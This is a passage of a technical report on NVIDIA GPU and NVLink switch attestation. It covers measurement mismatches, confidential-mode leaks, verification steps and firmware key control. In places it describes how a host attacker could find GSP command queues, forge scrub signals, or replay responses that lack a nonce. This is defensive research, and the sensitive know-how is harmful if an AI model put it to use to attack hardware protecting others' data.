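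The remedy is to measure the driver from the CPU side. Confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. The CPU can attest to the software that started in that machine, and the developer suggests extending this to the driver with Linux tools that check files as the system loads them. The customer must then verify both the CPU and GPU reports and confirm that they describe the same running system. In an ordinary training cluster without confidential virtual machines, the operator needs another way to establish which driver is running.

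### When a measurement does not match

A mismatch in a GPU's measurements may indicate an attack, but it can also have a harmless cause. NVIDIA describes one in an advisory about Hopper GPUs. Some of these GPUs had faulty memory channels, and instead of replacing the GPUs, NVIDIA allowed a diagnostic procedure to disable the channels permanently by programming fuses. The GPUs continued to work normally, but the new fuse settings changed their measurements. Drivers before release 550.127.05 did not accept the new values, so attestation failed. NVIDIA fixed this with a driver update.

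A less clear case comes from lripoll96, a customer who uses H100s on Google Cloud in confidential virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX technology. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, posted on the public issue tracker for NVIDIA's attestation software, nvTrust, the customer reports that attestation repeatedly failed because one record, number 9, did not match. The failure appeared after both the customer and Google had rebooted the virtual machine. Rebooting again did not help, and only a full stop and start cleared the fault. Users had discussed the same problem in an earlier issue.

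Malicious firmware is unlikely to explain this pattern, since an attacker who had changed the flash would usually want the change to survive a full restart. A more likely cause is a difference in how thoroughly the GPU resets. The H100 keeps its measurements in registers that firmware can extend, which normally means hashing the old value together with the new measurement and storing the result. If a reboot reloaded some firmware but left the old value in register 9, the register would end up with a different value than after a clean start. This is only a guess, and a stop and start could also clear the fault by moving a cloud customer to another physical GPU.

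The operator cannot tell from the index which component changed, because NVIDIA's reference files use generic names such as `Measurement_1`. NVIDIA's verifier can list the mismatched records with their expected and actual values, but both values are hashes, so the operator needs someone at NVIDIA to explain them.

Frequent attestation failures are dangerous because staff get used to them. If a cluster's GPUs regularly fail attestation after a reboot and pass after another, an operator may write a script that restarts the machine until they pass. The script would fix the harmless fault, but it could also hide an intermittent attack. A safer script would save every failed report and withhold secrets, such as the keys that decrypt a model, until the GPU passes.

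There is no sign that H100 attestation fails this often in general. Census Labs' *challenging the boundaries of cc* reports that the core attestation steps worked as expected in tests of the same combination, TDX with H100s on early-access Google machines.

### Which processor signs the report?

NVIDIA's own statements differ on which of three processors handles attestation. In the forum thread about the root of trust, the NVIDIA engineer says it is the GSP, whose firmware has an SPDM partition that handles the messages and an attestation partition that signs them. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 NVIDIA conference talk that names the FSP, and NVIDIA patents that name SEC2. They also describe SEC2 as the processor that handles attestation, and add that only SEC2 can read the identity key.

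Some details in their paper fit the GSP better. They found that the SPDM responder, the program that answers the verifier's requests, runs on the GSP, and they link the device identity certificate to the GSP's boot ROM. The Google Cloud customer's bug report similarly labels the GPU "GH100 A01 GSP BROM", and GH100 is the H100's chip design. So the GSP is the most likely signer on the H100. Patents often cover designs that a company never builds, so they are weaker evidence than an engineer's description of the finished product.

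Gu and colleagues argue that the answer makes no difference to security, because a customer has to trust both the FSP and SEC2 either way. That is reasonable for a customer whose main worry is an untrusted host. The answer matters more after someone finds a flaw in one of the processors. For example, if an attacker can run code on SEC2 and that code can use the signing key, operators can no longer trust reports from the affected GPUs. If the code cannot use the key, attestation may still help operators find those GPUs.

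### What an untrusted host can still see

In normal operation, an administrator of the host can read and change a GPU's control registers and memory over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the CPU. Secure boot does not prevent this, because the firmware is working as NVIDIA intended. Confidential mode adds a firewall that blocks access to protected GPU memory and to most registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall and then examined the data that still has to cross PCIe.

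The researchers used a server with two 84-core AMD EPYC 9634 processors and eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each. Confidential mode on this server did not support several GPUs at once, so they assigned a single H100 to a confidential virtual machine. They used two such virtual machines, one with driver 550.54.15 and one with driver 570.86.15. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, so they could add their own recording code. For closed components, they substituted modified libraries to watch the calls passing through.

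#### The register scan

The H100 exposes its registers to the host through a 16 MB window. The researchers wrote a program that reads the whole window four bytes at a time, which takes 4,194,304 reads, and ran it with confidential mode off and on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
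| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With confidential mode off, about 333,000 reads returned a value. The firewall blocked all but 1,042 of these, or about one in 300. The researchers could not establish what most of the remaining locations do, because NVIDIA does not publish the register specifications. Some are probably harmless, since operators still need to manage the GPU, and the researchers ask NVIDIA to explain the rest. The scan tested only reads. A location that returns zero might still accept a write, which could do more damage than a read.

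#### Plaintext beside encrypted data

The GPU cannot read the encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine, so data passes between them through staging buffers in ordinary memory. Because the host can also access these buffers, the sender first encrypts or signs the data with keys that both sides derive from the master secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of these keys on the H100. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic to SEC2, and 32 belong to the copy engines, which move large blocks of data.

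The researchers found six data paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. They could examine five of them closely:

| Data path | Protected | Still exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message sizes |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | Timing that separates large transfers from small ones |
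| Reports of GPU memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically | Most commands and progress signals | SEC2's command queue and its progress signals |
| Memory scrubbing, which erases freed memory | Integrity of the erase commands | The commands themselves and the completion signals |

The path for driver commands has the most significant leak. An attacker on the host first has to find the command queue in a large memory. This is easy because a table of addresses in the unprotected area begins with its own address, so the attacker can check the start of each 4,096-byte page until one contains that page's own address. The table's 129 entries lead to the headers and elements of the command and reply queues.

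From there the attacker can use the headers to see when the driver sends a command, and the number of queue elements that a long command occupies can reveal its type. The attacker could also change the read and write positions, which might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues extracted the plaintext headers from memory, though the contents of the commands stayed encrypted. They present changing the positions only as a possibility.

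The researchers timed 4,394 memory transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took roughly the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but would learn nothing directly about their contents.

The scrubbing path has a different weakness. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so it sends its signal that an erasure has finished through the staging buffer unprotected. An attacker who forged this signal might make the driver treat memory as clean before the erasure had finished. NVIDIA may be planning to fix part of this weakness, because newer drivers create a key for encrypting scrubbing data but do not yet use it.

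Model weights normally travel by the sixth path, CUDA, whose main software is closed-source. The researchers saw CUDA request keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, and they infer that it encrypts large transfers such as weights before they enter the staging buffer. They found no leak of weights and no way to run unsigned firmware, but they could not assess the path's actual security, which they mark as unknown. They sent all their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

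### What changed with Blackwell

Blackwell keeps the main steps of Hopper's boot sequence. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP verifies the FMC in both generations, and the FMC then verifies GSP-RM. The format of the chain-of-trust message differs. Hubbard's (2026) kernel patch sets version 1 of the exchange for Hopper and version 2 for Blackwell, and Hubbard (2025) notes on the kernel mailing list that the signatures also differ in size.

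Some Blackwell chips may start their GSP through SEC2 instead. Gu and colleagues inferred this from NVIDIA's driver code, and a customer's error log supports the inference. In the forum thread *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the driver of a small desktop machine with a Blackwell chip stops with the error "SEC2 secure boot partition timed out". AI servers use a different Blackwell chip. Hubbard's 2026 patch includes FSP code for GB100, the data-centre Blackwell design, so GPUs such as the B200 very probably still start through the FSP.

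NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes Blackwell attestation as using a private signing key that is fused into the GPU at manufacture and never exposed to software, firmware or the host. It does not specify which processor signs. If firmware has no access to the key, a hardware circuit must sign on its behalf. That would limit the damage from a firmware flaw, because an attacker might misuse the key while in control of the GPU but could not copy it and use it elsewhere.

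Blackwell can also encrypt more of the GPU's connections. When all eight GPUs of a Hopper server are assigned to one confidential virtual machine, the NVLink traffic between them remains unencrypted. Blackwell can encrypt this traffic for up to eight GPUs. Its hardware can also encrypt the PCIe link to the CPU directly, which would remove the need for staging buffers, but the CPU, the operating system and NVIDIA's driver must support this too. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell both still used staging buffers with driver release 590, and that Linux gained its first support for PCIe encryption in February 2026. Until servers adopt PCIe encryption, Blackwell GPUs probably expose much of the same plaintext metadata that the researchers found on the H100.

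## What NVIDIA's NVLink switch trays measure and report

In a GB200 NVL72 rack, the 72 GPUs exchange data through separate NVLink switch trays, so parts of a model's weights pass through these trays during training. Each tray contains two NVSwitch chips, a BMC, an FPGA and a CPU module that runs NVOS, NVIDIA's Linux-based operating system for switches. Malicious NVSwitch firmware could copy or alter the data it forwards while the GPUs continued to produce valid attestation reports.

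NVIDIA explains the switch tray's measurements in much more detail than those of its GPUs. The GPU reference files use names such as `Measurement_1`, but for the switch tray NVIDIA publishes what each numbered entry means. An operator who sees a mismatch can therefore often work out the cause without asking NVIDIA.

### Five external roots of trust and a TPM

Six chips on the tray can sign reports, according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*. Five are external roots of trust (ERoTs), and the sixth is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that most PCs also contain.

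| Reporting chip | What it covers | Where a verifier can get the report |
|---|---|---|
| BMC ERoT | BMC firmware | BMC or NVOS |
| FPGA ERoT | FPGA configuration | BMC or NVOS |
| CPU ERoT | UEFI boot firmware | BMC or NVOS |
| NVSwitch ERoTs (one per chip) | NVSwitch firmware | BMC or NVOS |
| TPM | NVOS boot loaders and some UEFI settings | NVOS only |

The ERoTs use SPDM 1.1, and all six chips use SHA-384 hashes and 384-bit elliptic-curve signatures. Each protected component has two flash memories for its firmware, and its ERoT reports on both. The ERoT also reports on the two regions of internal flash that hold its own firmware.

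As the tray's CPU starts, each stage of the boot software sends the TPM a hash of the next stage. The TPM updates one of its platform configuration registers (PCRs) by combining the hash with the register's current value. Software can add to a PCR in this way but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious boot loader cannot erase the record of its own loading. On request, the TPM signs the PCR values together with a nonce.

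NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists eight PCRs but gives reference values for only PCR 0, which covers the core boot firmware, and PCR 7, which covers the Secure Boot policy and its keys. PCR 4, which covers the boot loaders and the kernel, has no reference value. The *TPM* page in NVIDIA's NVOS manual for InfiniBand switches describes how NVOS fills PCR 4. The UEFI firmware measures a small first loader called shim, shim measures the GRUB boot loader, and GRUB measures the kernel. The NVLink trays probably follow the same order.

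A verifier that has only NVIDIA's reference values can confirm that Secure Boot was on and used the expected keys, but not which kernel started. Booting an old, validly signed kernel with a known flaw would normally leave PCR 7 unchanged. Operators can check the kernel themselves by recording PCR 4 on a tray they trust after each NVOS release and comparing the other trays' values with it.

### The 64 measurements

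Each ERoT returns 64 measurements. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* describes them for switch trays with ERoT firmware version 01.04.0009 or later. Twenty-eight of the measurements have reference values, 12 contain information without a reference value, and 24 are unused or reserved.

| Group | Numbers | Contents | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and identity | 1, 2, 64 | Format version, type of component, device identifier | Yes |
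| ERoT firmware | 4–6, 27–28 | Hash of the running firmware; hashes of both stored copies and their headers | Yes |
| Component firmware | 9–10, 31–32, 62–63 | Hashes of both stored copies, of the firmware that booted, and of their metadata | Yes |
| Security version numbers | 18–19 | One number for each stored copy of the component's firmware | Yes |
| Fuses and settings | 13–17, 20, 45 | Anti-rollback and key-revocation fuses for the ERoT and the component; the ERoT's permanent configuration and other settings | Yes |
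| Accepted signing keys | 46–49 | Hashes of the keys for ERoT firmware and component firmware | Yes |
| Debug-token history | 51 | Whether a token was installed, whether one is installed now, and the number of installations | Yes |
| Debug-token details | 50 | Device serial number, nonce and ERoT firmware version | No |
| Descriptive data | 26, 35–44 | ERoT serial number, firmware versions, build dates, boot status and similar | No |
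| Unused or reserved | 3, 7–8, 11–12, 21–25, 29–30, 33–34, 52–61 | Nothing meaningful | No |

Because running and stored ERoT firmware have separate entries, an operator can check after an update which trays still need the full power cycle that activates the new firmware. Measurement 4 should still show the old hash on those trays.

NVIDIA describes the hashes of the two stored copies of the component's firmware as "cached". This suggests that the ERoT calculates them at certain times, such as at start-up or after an update, and returns the saved hashes when a verifier requests them. If so, a later change to the flash would not appear in the reported hashes until the ERoT recalculated them.

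Two trays may run the same firmware release and report the same firmware hashes, yet one may still accept an older, vulnerable release because nobody has raised its minimum version. Fuse measurements 14 and 16 show this difference, and measurements 15 and 17 show differences in which signing keys have been revoked.

A debug token unlocks debugging functions on one particular device, and someone who can debug an ERoT may be able to bypass its checks. NVIDIA includes measurement 51, the debug token count, in the reference values, and the expected count is presumably zero. If so, and if the ERoT keeps the count permanently, a tray that engineers unlocked for a repair could fail attestation even after they removed the token. That would inconvenience the operator, but it would also prevent an intruder from using a token and removing it unnoticed.

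NVIDIA instructs verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. This makes sense for serial numbers, because no published file could contain the right one for every tray. But operators should still check the serial number or the device certificate against their own records. Otherwise, a compromised BMC could forward a request to a healthy tray and return that tray's signed response, which would match the reference values.

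The numbering may also change with new ERoT firmware, so NVIDIA tells verifiers to take the structure from the reference values for each release instead of hard-coding the table.

### One verification from start to finish

The reference values for checking an NVSwitch on a tray come in a CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), a file format that the internet standards body IETF is still drafting. According to NVIDIA's *CoRIM Structure* (2026), each CoRIM belongs to one firmware release and contains one or more CoMIDs, each holding the expected values for one kind of device. On the switch tray, each CoMID covers both an ERoT and the component it protects.

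1. The operator obtains the CoRIM for the release that the tray should be running and checks its signature. NVIDIA's *COSE Validation* describes a chain of three certificates, from NVIDIA's root for CoRIM files down to the certificate that signed this file.
2. The verifier logs in to the BMC through its dedicated Ethernet port and requests `/redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity`. The BMC returns a list of the five ERoTs, including `MGX_ERoT_NVSwitch_0`.
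3. The verifier fetches that ERoT's certificates from slot 0, which holds the NVIDIA chain, and checks them up to an NVIDIA root certificate that it already has.
4. The verifier generates a fresh nonce and sends a `SPDMGetSignedMeasurements` request. It specifies the nonce, certificate slot 0 and the value `0xFF`, which means all measurements.
5. The BMC starts a task and collects the measurements from the ERoT over SPDM. The verifier asks for the task's status until it is complete. In a sample log in NVIDIA's *User Interface Redfish Commands*, the task for the BMC's ERoT takes about one second.
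6. The verifier downloads the result, a block of encoded data with a signature at the end.
7. The verifier checks the signature with the public key from the ERoT's certificate, and confirms that the nonce in the data is the one from step 4.
8. Measurement 64 identifies the matching CoMID. The verifier compares the 28 measurements that have reference values and ignores the rest. If they all match, the NVSwitch and its ERoT pass.

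The manual's sample data for step 6 shows what the ERoT signs. Once decoded, the data begins with a copy of the request, including the SPDM version, the code that requests all measurements, a 32-byte nonce and slot 0. The ERoT's response follows, with 64 measurement blocks that take up 2,313 bytes. Because the signature covers both the request and the response, a compromised BMC cannot attach an old set of measurements to a new nonce.

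The verifier then repeats steps 3 to 8 for the other four ERoTs. It collects the TPM's report separately through NVOS, over the network ports that connect to the CPU module. A compromised NVOS could therefore withhold evidence about its own boot, but it could not forge the TPM's signature.

#### Shortcuts that weaken the check

NVIDIA's *SPDM Commands* documents a second route, through NVOS, to the same five ERoTs. On this route, the BMC generates the nonce if the operator omits it. An operator who relies on that nonce has no protection against a compromised BMC replaying an old response. NVIDIA's sample Redfish command for starting a measurement also omits the nonce, so an operator who copies it into a script would have the same problem.

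Operators can also easily skip checking the signature on the reference file. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* gives a short procedure for reading a CoRIM with an open-source tool called `cocli`. The operator removes the first six bytes of the file, extracts the CoMIDs and converts them to JSON. None of these steps checks who signed the file, so an attacker who could replace it on the operator's systems could add the hash of malicious firmware to the expected values.

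The verifier has to check the CoRIM's signature and trace the signing certificate back to NVIDIA's root. The CoRIM itself contains the address for downloading that certificate, so a forged file could point to the forger's certificate and pass the signature check.

Operators may also have to look for these files in a different place from the ones for network cards. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* lists files for three generations of ConnectX network cards and the BlueField-3 card as available from its public reference service, but lists none for the switch trays. NVIDIA provides the tray's reference values with its firmware releases.

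### Why a healthy tray can fail

A tray can fail attestation for several minutes after a successful update, because a component's two flash slots don't match until a background copy finishes. This copy runs after the component has started from the new firmware. NVIDIA's reference files give the same expected value for both slots, which is correct only once the copy is complete.

Suppose that the old NVSwitch firmware has the hash `e5d3` and the new firmware has `7c20`. If the ERoT refreshes its saved hashes whenever a slot changes, the measurements develop as follows:

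| Moment | Active slot (9) | Inactive slot (10) | Booted firmware (62) | Comparison with the new reference file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | `e5d3` | `e5d3` | `e5d3` | Fails, but matches the old file |
| New image written, NVSwitch not restarted | `e5d3` | `7c20` | `e5d3` | Fails |
| NVSwitch restarted, copy unfinished | `7c20` | `e5d3` | `7c20` | Fails on the inactive slot |
| Copy finished | `7c20` | `7c20` | `7c20` | Passes |

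In the third row, the NVSwitch is running the correct firmware, but measurement 10 still does not match. Measurement 32, which covers the inactive copy's metadata, will probably fail too, as will measurement 19 if the new release has a higher security version number. An update to the ERoT's own firmware causes the same temporary mismatch in measurements 6 and 28.

NVIDIA's *Background Copy for Targeted Components* includes a log of a BMC copy. The update tool, which waits up to 10 minutes by default, checked the two slots every 20 seconds until they matched after 7 minutes and 25 seconds. An operator who runs attestation immediately after the restart will therefore see a failure on almost every component the update changed.

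The mismatch can also last much longer. If automatic background copying is off and a copy is pending, the slots may stay different until someone starts the copy. One sample response in NVIDIA's manual shows the CPU's ERoT in this state, with the copy's status given as "Pending".

Operators can usually tell an unfinished copy from tampering by comparing the inactive-slot measurements with the previous release's reference file. If every mismatch is in an inactive slot and the values match the old file, the copy has probably not finished. A value that matches neither release needs investigation. The BMC also reports the copy's status, but the ERoT does not sign it, so a compromised BMC could falsify it. Operators should use this status only to decide when to request new signed measurements.

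Partial updates can cause similar failures. NVIDIA distributes the BMC and FPGA firmware in one package with one CoRIM, so the FPGA may no longer match if an operator updates only the BMC. The two NVSwitches share a single CoMID because they should always run the same firmware, and one will fail briefly if the other updates first. NVOS also includes NVSwitch firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Upgrading System Firmware*, and tries to update the switches automatically when an operator installs a new version. An operator who treats this as an ordinary operating system update may forget that the NVSwitches now need a new reference file.

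Fuses are another possible cause. The BMC has commands that raise a component's minimum security version and revoke its signing keys, and these should change measurements 16 and 17. If a reference file allows only one fuse state, trays will fail if the operator has not run the commands on them, even though their firmware is current.

### The NVLink 6 switch chip reports on itself

The NVLink 6 switch chip, which NVIDIA uses with its Rubin GPUs, answers SPDM requests itself, whereas on the GB200 tray a separate chip answers requests about each NVSwitch. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* lists the NVLink 6 chip with the ERoTs as a device that supports SPDM over MCTP, the protocol that carries messages between management chips on a board. A BMC should therefore be able to query it much as it queries an ERoT.

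Some earlier NVSwitches could also produce evidence about themselves, but through a route that was designed for confidential computing and depends on NVIDIA's software on the server. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* describes software that collects attestation evidence from LS10 NVSwitches, the type on Hopper baseboards, and sends it to NVIDIA's remote service for verification. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows that NVIDIA's public reference service already had entries for NVSwitch firmware in April 2025. With SPDM, an operator can check the switch through the management network without relying on the server's operating system.

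NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists 51 measurements for the new chip. Of these, 17 have reference values, 32 are reserved, and two describe only the individual device.

| Subject | ERoT on the GB200 tray | NVLink 6 switch chip |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | ERoT and component, with two stored copies of each | Security controller and main firmware, with one hash each |
| Settings | ERoT's permanent configuration and other settings | Separate hashes for NVIDIA's settings, the server maker's settings and the hardware configuration |
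| Anti-rollback | Security version numbers and fuse hashes | Security version numbers only |
| Signing keys | Hashes of accepted keys and of revocation fuses | No separate entry |
| Debug tokens | Current state and number of installations | Three kinds of token, each with its current state and any use since the last reset |
| Link to certificates | No separate entry | Two firmware identifiers that should match the certificates |

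The separate settings hashes make a mismatch easier to investigate. If only the server maker's settings have changed, the operator knows to ask the server maker.

The two firmware identifiers connect the measurements to the chip's certificates, because a verifier can check that an identifier in the signed measurements matches the value in the corresponding certificate. NVIDIA does not define these identifiers for the switch, but its *ConnectX-9 Certificates* defines them for a related network card. On that card, the first identifier is a hash of the hardware configuration and the first rewritable code, and the second is a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The switch uses the same names and certificate levels, so its identifiers probably have the same meaning.

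The table for the new chip has no entries for active and inactive slots, so an unfinished background copy should no longer cause a mismatch. But a verifier also can't see whether a spare slot, if the chip has one, still holds an old release. The table also has no fuse or key entries. NVIDIA may have included this information in the hardware configuration hash, but then a verifier couldn't tell which fuse had changed.

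The chip also keeps a weaker record of debug tokens than the ERoT does. The reference value requires every token bit to be clear, so a token in use causes a failure, but the chip records only whether someone has applied a token since the last reset. An attacker who used a token, removed it and reset the chip would apparently leave no trace in this measurement, though the ERoT's installation count might still reveal the token's use.

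#### The chip's internal root of trust

NVIDIA does not describe the root of trust inside the NVLink 6 switch, but one of the switch's measurements is a hash of "PSC FW". NVIDIA defines the PSC, or Platform Security Controller, as a security engine built into some of its devices, and identifies it as the internal root of trust on BlueField network cards. The PSC probably has the same role in the switch.

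The PSC's firmware is rewritable, so it must be checked before it runs, most likely by fixed code in the chip's ROM, as in NVIDIA's GPUs. If the switch also follows the ConnectX-9 design, its signing key depends on its firmware through DICE. The claims about the ROM and the key are inferences from related products.

It is also unclear whether the new tray keeps an ERoT for each switch chip. Without one, the switch chip would lose its independent second check, just as the GPUs on the GB200 compute tray have very probably lost theirs.

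### What no measurement covers

The ERoT's 64 measurements, like attestation in general, do not cover what happens inside a component after it boots. An attacker who exploits a bug in running NVSwitch firmware could read data passing through the switch while every measurement still matched. A restart would normally remove such an attacker, so regular restarts add some protection.

None of the measurements covers the contents of memory either. The NVSwitch briefly holds the data it forwards, and it also stores the routing tables that determine where the data goes. A change to those tables could send traffic to the wrong GPU without altering the firmware. NVIDIA's documents list hashes of firmware configuration for the NVLink 6 chip, but they do not indicate that the hashes cover the current routing tables.

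NVOS leaves a larger gap. NVIDIA gives its size as 2.3 GB, but the TPM's record of the boot chain ends with the kernel and omits the many programs and settings that NVOS loads later. An intruder with administrator rights could alter one of these programs, and the change would survive a restart unless NVOS has another protection that checks its files. NVOS also installs the NVSwitch firmware. The ERoTs should still reject an unsigned image, but the intruder could try to install an older signed one.

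Some parts of the tray have no ERoT. In its sample firmware inventory, NVIDIA lists a CPLD but no ERoT for it, and notes that every component except the CPLD reports a meaningful version. NVIDIA supplies separate firmware files for the CPLD and for the transceivers, the modules that connect cables to a switch. An operator can install the right files on these parts but cannot get a signed report of the firmware they are running.

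The tray also has no single signed report covering all of it. An NVL72 rack has nine switch trays, so a full check involves 45 ERoT reports and nine TPM reports, and the verifier has to use its own inventory to confirm that they come from the right rack. NVIDIA is working on this for the next generation. It has published certificates for the Vera Rubin switch tray in its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*, and the programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, lists a talk on attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as one trusted system.

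## Who can sign, revoke and unlock NVIDIA firmware

The security checks in NVIDIA's servers depend on keys that NVIDIA holds. NVIDIA signs the firmware, certifies each chip's identity, publishes the measurements a verifier should expect, and very probably approves requests to unlock a device for debugging. The server's owner decides which releases to install and, on at least some boards, when to permanently block old releases and keys.

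An attacker who gained one of these powers would not automatically have the others. Malicious firmware signed with a stolen firmware-signing key would pass secure boot, but its hash would not match any genuine reference file. To defeat that check too, the attacker would also need the key for reference files, which could be used to publish the malicious hash as an expected value. The reference-file key alone would not be enough, because the firmware would still fail secure boot.

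| Power | Who holds it | What the server's owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing firmware | NVIDIA | Choose among signed releases; possibly require a second signature |
| Certifying device identity | NVIDIA, with separate authorities for its factories | Record each device's certificates on delivery and reject unknown devices |
| Publishing reference values | NVIDIA | Keep a stricter list |
| Revoking firmware keys and versions | NVIDIA creates the replacements; on switch trays, the owner can trigger the change | Decide when each device stops accepting the old ones |
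| Issuing debug tokens | Very probably NVIDIA | Request, install and remove them |

### Signing firmware

Owners can inspect and protect the BMC and GPU firmware that NVIDIA supplies, but they cannot replace it with their own because the chips check for NVIDIA's signature. NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* includes commands that show the "signing type" of the BMC and HMC firmware on a GB200 tray. The signing type probably distinguishes production firmware from debug builds.

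The same guide recommends turning on hardware write protection after an update. But a single command to the BMC turns it off, so it does little to stop an intruder who has the BMC's administrator password.

The switch tray's external roots of trust (ERoTs) may also support an owner's key. A sample response in NVIDIA's BMC manual lists the actions `CAKInstall`, `CAKLock` and `DOTTokenInstall` for an NVSwitch's ERoT. The same abbreviations appear in a design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware specifications. In that design, CAK stands for Code Authentication Key and DOT for Device Ownership Transfer, a scheme in which the owner adds a second-stage signature to firmware.

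If NVIDIA follows that design, an owner could make a tray reject any firmware that the owner had not also signed. Someone who stole NVIDIA's key could not then install malicious firmware on that tray. The owner still could not run firmware without NVIDIA's signature. The only evidence linking the design to NVIDIA's commands is that the names match, so buyers should ask NVIDIA whether production trays support it.

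Owners have more control over the operating system than over the firmware. On BlueField network cards, they can add and delete the certificates that UEFI Secure Boot uses, according to NVIDIA's manual. Those certificates determine which operating system the card starts, but don't affect the keys for the firmware beneath it.

### Certifying devices

All ERoTs carry certificates that lead back to an NVIDIA root certificate, and NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from anyone else (NVIDIA, 2026). An owner therefore cannot remove NVIDIA from the chain by installing a company certificate on an ERoT. According to NVIDIA, only the attesting chips hold or can use the private keys.

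According to NVIDIA (2026), the root authority for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on the switch tray certifies an intermediate authority at NVIDIA's headquarters. That authority certifies the factory authorities, which certify the key in each TPM. This keeps the root key away from production lines, but a thief who stole one factory's key could still create certificates for counterfeit devices. If NVIDIA revoked that factory's certificate, every genuine tray certified under it would fail attestation too.

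The owner's inventory is again the best defence, because a counterfeit will not match any entry even if its certificate is valid. The inventory does not help if the counterfeit arrived in the original delivery.

The TPM also has an endorsement key, which its manufacturer certifies. The TPM standard lets a verifier use this key to confirm that an attestation key is in the same chip, so in principle an owner could establish the TPM's identity without relying on NVIDIA's certificates. The ERoTs have no such alternative, and they cover more of the tray's firmware than the TPM does.

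### Revoking keys and old versions

A sample response in NVIDIA's manual for the switch tray's BMC shows how revocation works. The ERoT tracks 64 numbered keys for BMC firmware. It accepts seven, numbers 25 to 31, of which 25 is active, and has revoked the other 57. Since the revoked keys include every number above 31, NVIDIA probably hasn't just revoked keys in numerical order, and may reserve blocks of numbers for different products.

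Suppose that someone steals key 25. Recovery would require several steps:

1. NVIDIA signs a new BMC release with key 26.
2. The owner installs it and waits for the background copy, so that both flash slots contain firmware with the new signature.
3. The owner runs the `RevokeKeys` action, and the ERoT permanently stops accepting key 25.

The tray accepts the thief's firmware until step 3, even if the tray is running the new release. Revoking the key before the copy finishes could leave the BMC without a usable spare. `UpdateMinimumSecurityVersion` works similarly for old releases.

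These commands need their own safeguards, because an intruder with administrator access to the BMC might otherwise revoke the key that signed the installed firmware and permanently disable the tray. The ERoT also reports its "revocation mode" in its measurements, and NVIDIA's list includes a reference value for it, so a verifier can at least detect an unexpected change.

NVIDIA can revoke a certificate without the owner's action or consent, because verifiers check its status on NVIDIA's servers.

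### Issuing debug tokens

The switch manual describes how an engineer obtains a debug token. The operator has the BMC generate requests for all five ERoTs and downloads them as one file. Somebody then combines the requests with debug firmware and has "3s servers" sign the bundle. The operator installs the signed bundle through the BMC's normal update service.

NVIDIA very probably runs those servers, because a device accepts a token only if it can verify the signature, and owners have no documented way to add a signing key for tokens. The process is similar for NVIDIA's network cards and switches, where NVIDIA refers to a "dedicated signing server". NVIDIA provides a tool that creates token requests for every suitable device it finds from one host, and a second tool that can later match the signed tokens to the right devices and apply them. This is convenient for repairs on a large cluster,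 but it means a single approval could unlock many devices.

There are several kinds of token. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the ConnectX-8 network card, for example, reports separately on tokens for customer support, debug firmware and a third purpose abbreviated FRC. A customer-support token probably unlocks less than one that permits debug firmware.

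NVIDIA's *Operational Security Requirements* tells operators to make an unlocked compute tray safe again by removing the token and resetting or erasing the writable storage of the BMC, the HMC and the CPUs. Software that ran while the tray was unlocked could have left altered files or settings in that storage that would survive the token's removal.

The ERoT's token status also shows whether the tray is a production or debug system. This is worth checking on a used tray, since a debug system may accept firmware that a production system would reject.

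### What a verifier needs from NVIDIA's servers

NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation, which NVIDIA groups together as its Attestation Suite. Owners can replace some of what they do:

| What the verifier needs | NVIDIA's service | Offline substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Expected measurements | Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service | Files that the owner downloaded earlier or received with a firmware release |
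| Certificate status | OCSP service, which reports whether a certificate is revoked | A downloaded revocation list, where NVIDIA publishes one |
| Comparison and verdict | NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) | A verifier on the owner's machines |

The reference files are the easiest to store. In April 2025, a contributor to the IETF wiki found that anyone could download the RIM service's list of releases and then the file for a particular release. NVIDIA's certificate for signing ConnectX-7 reference files is valid from 2025 to the end of 2039, so an offline verifier could use such a file for years. NVIDIA also supplies a reference file, a certificate and a public key with its GB300 firmware. An attacker who replaced the firmware package could also replace the certificate, so the owner should compare it with a copy of NVIDIA's root from another source.

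Offline verifiers have more trouble with certificate status, because a stored list cannot include revocations issued after it was downloaded. The ConnectX-7 signing certificate includes an address for downloading a revocation list, which an owner could copy into an isolated network every week. NVIDIA's usual check for GPUs is stricter, because the verifier sends a nonce to the OCSP service and confirms that the same nonce comes back, which rules out a stored answer. An isolated site therefore has to relax this check or allow a restricted connection to NVIDIA.

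Online checks also give NVIDIA information about its customers. A certificate query reveals which certificate someone is checking, and an NRAS request contains a GPU's signed report, including its firmware versions. NVIDIA could probably link these requests to a customer by network address or account.

#### Intel's local verifier

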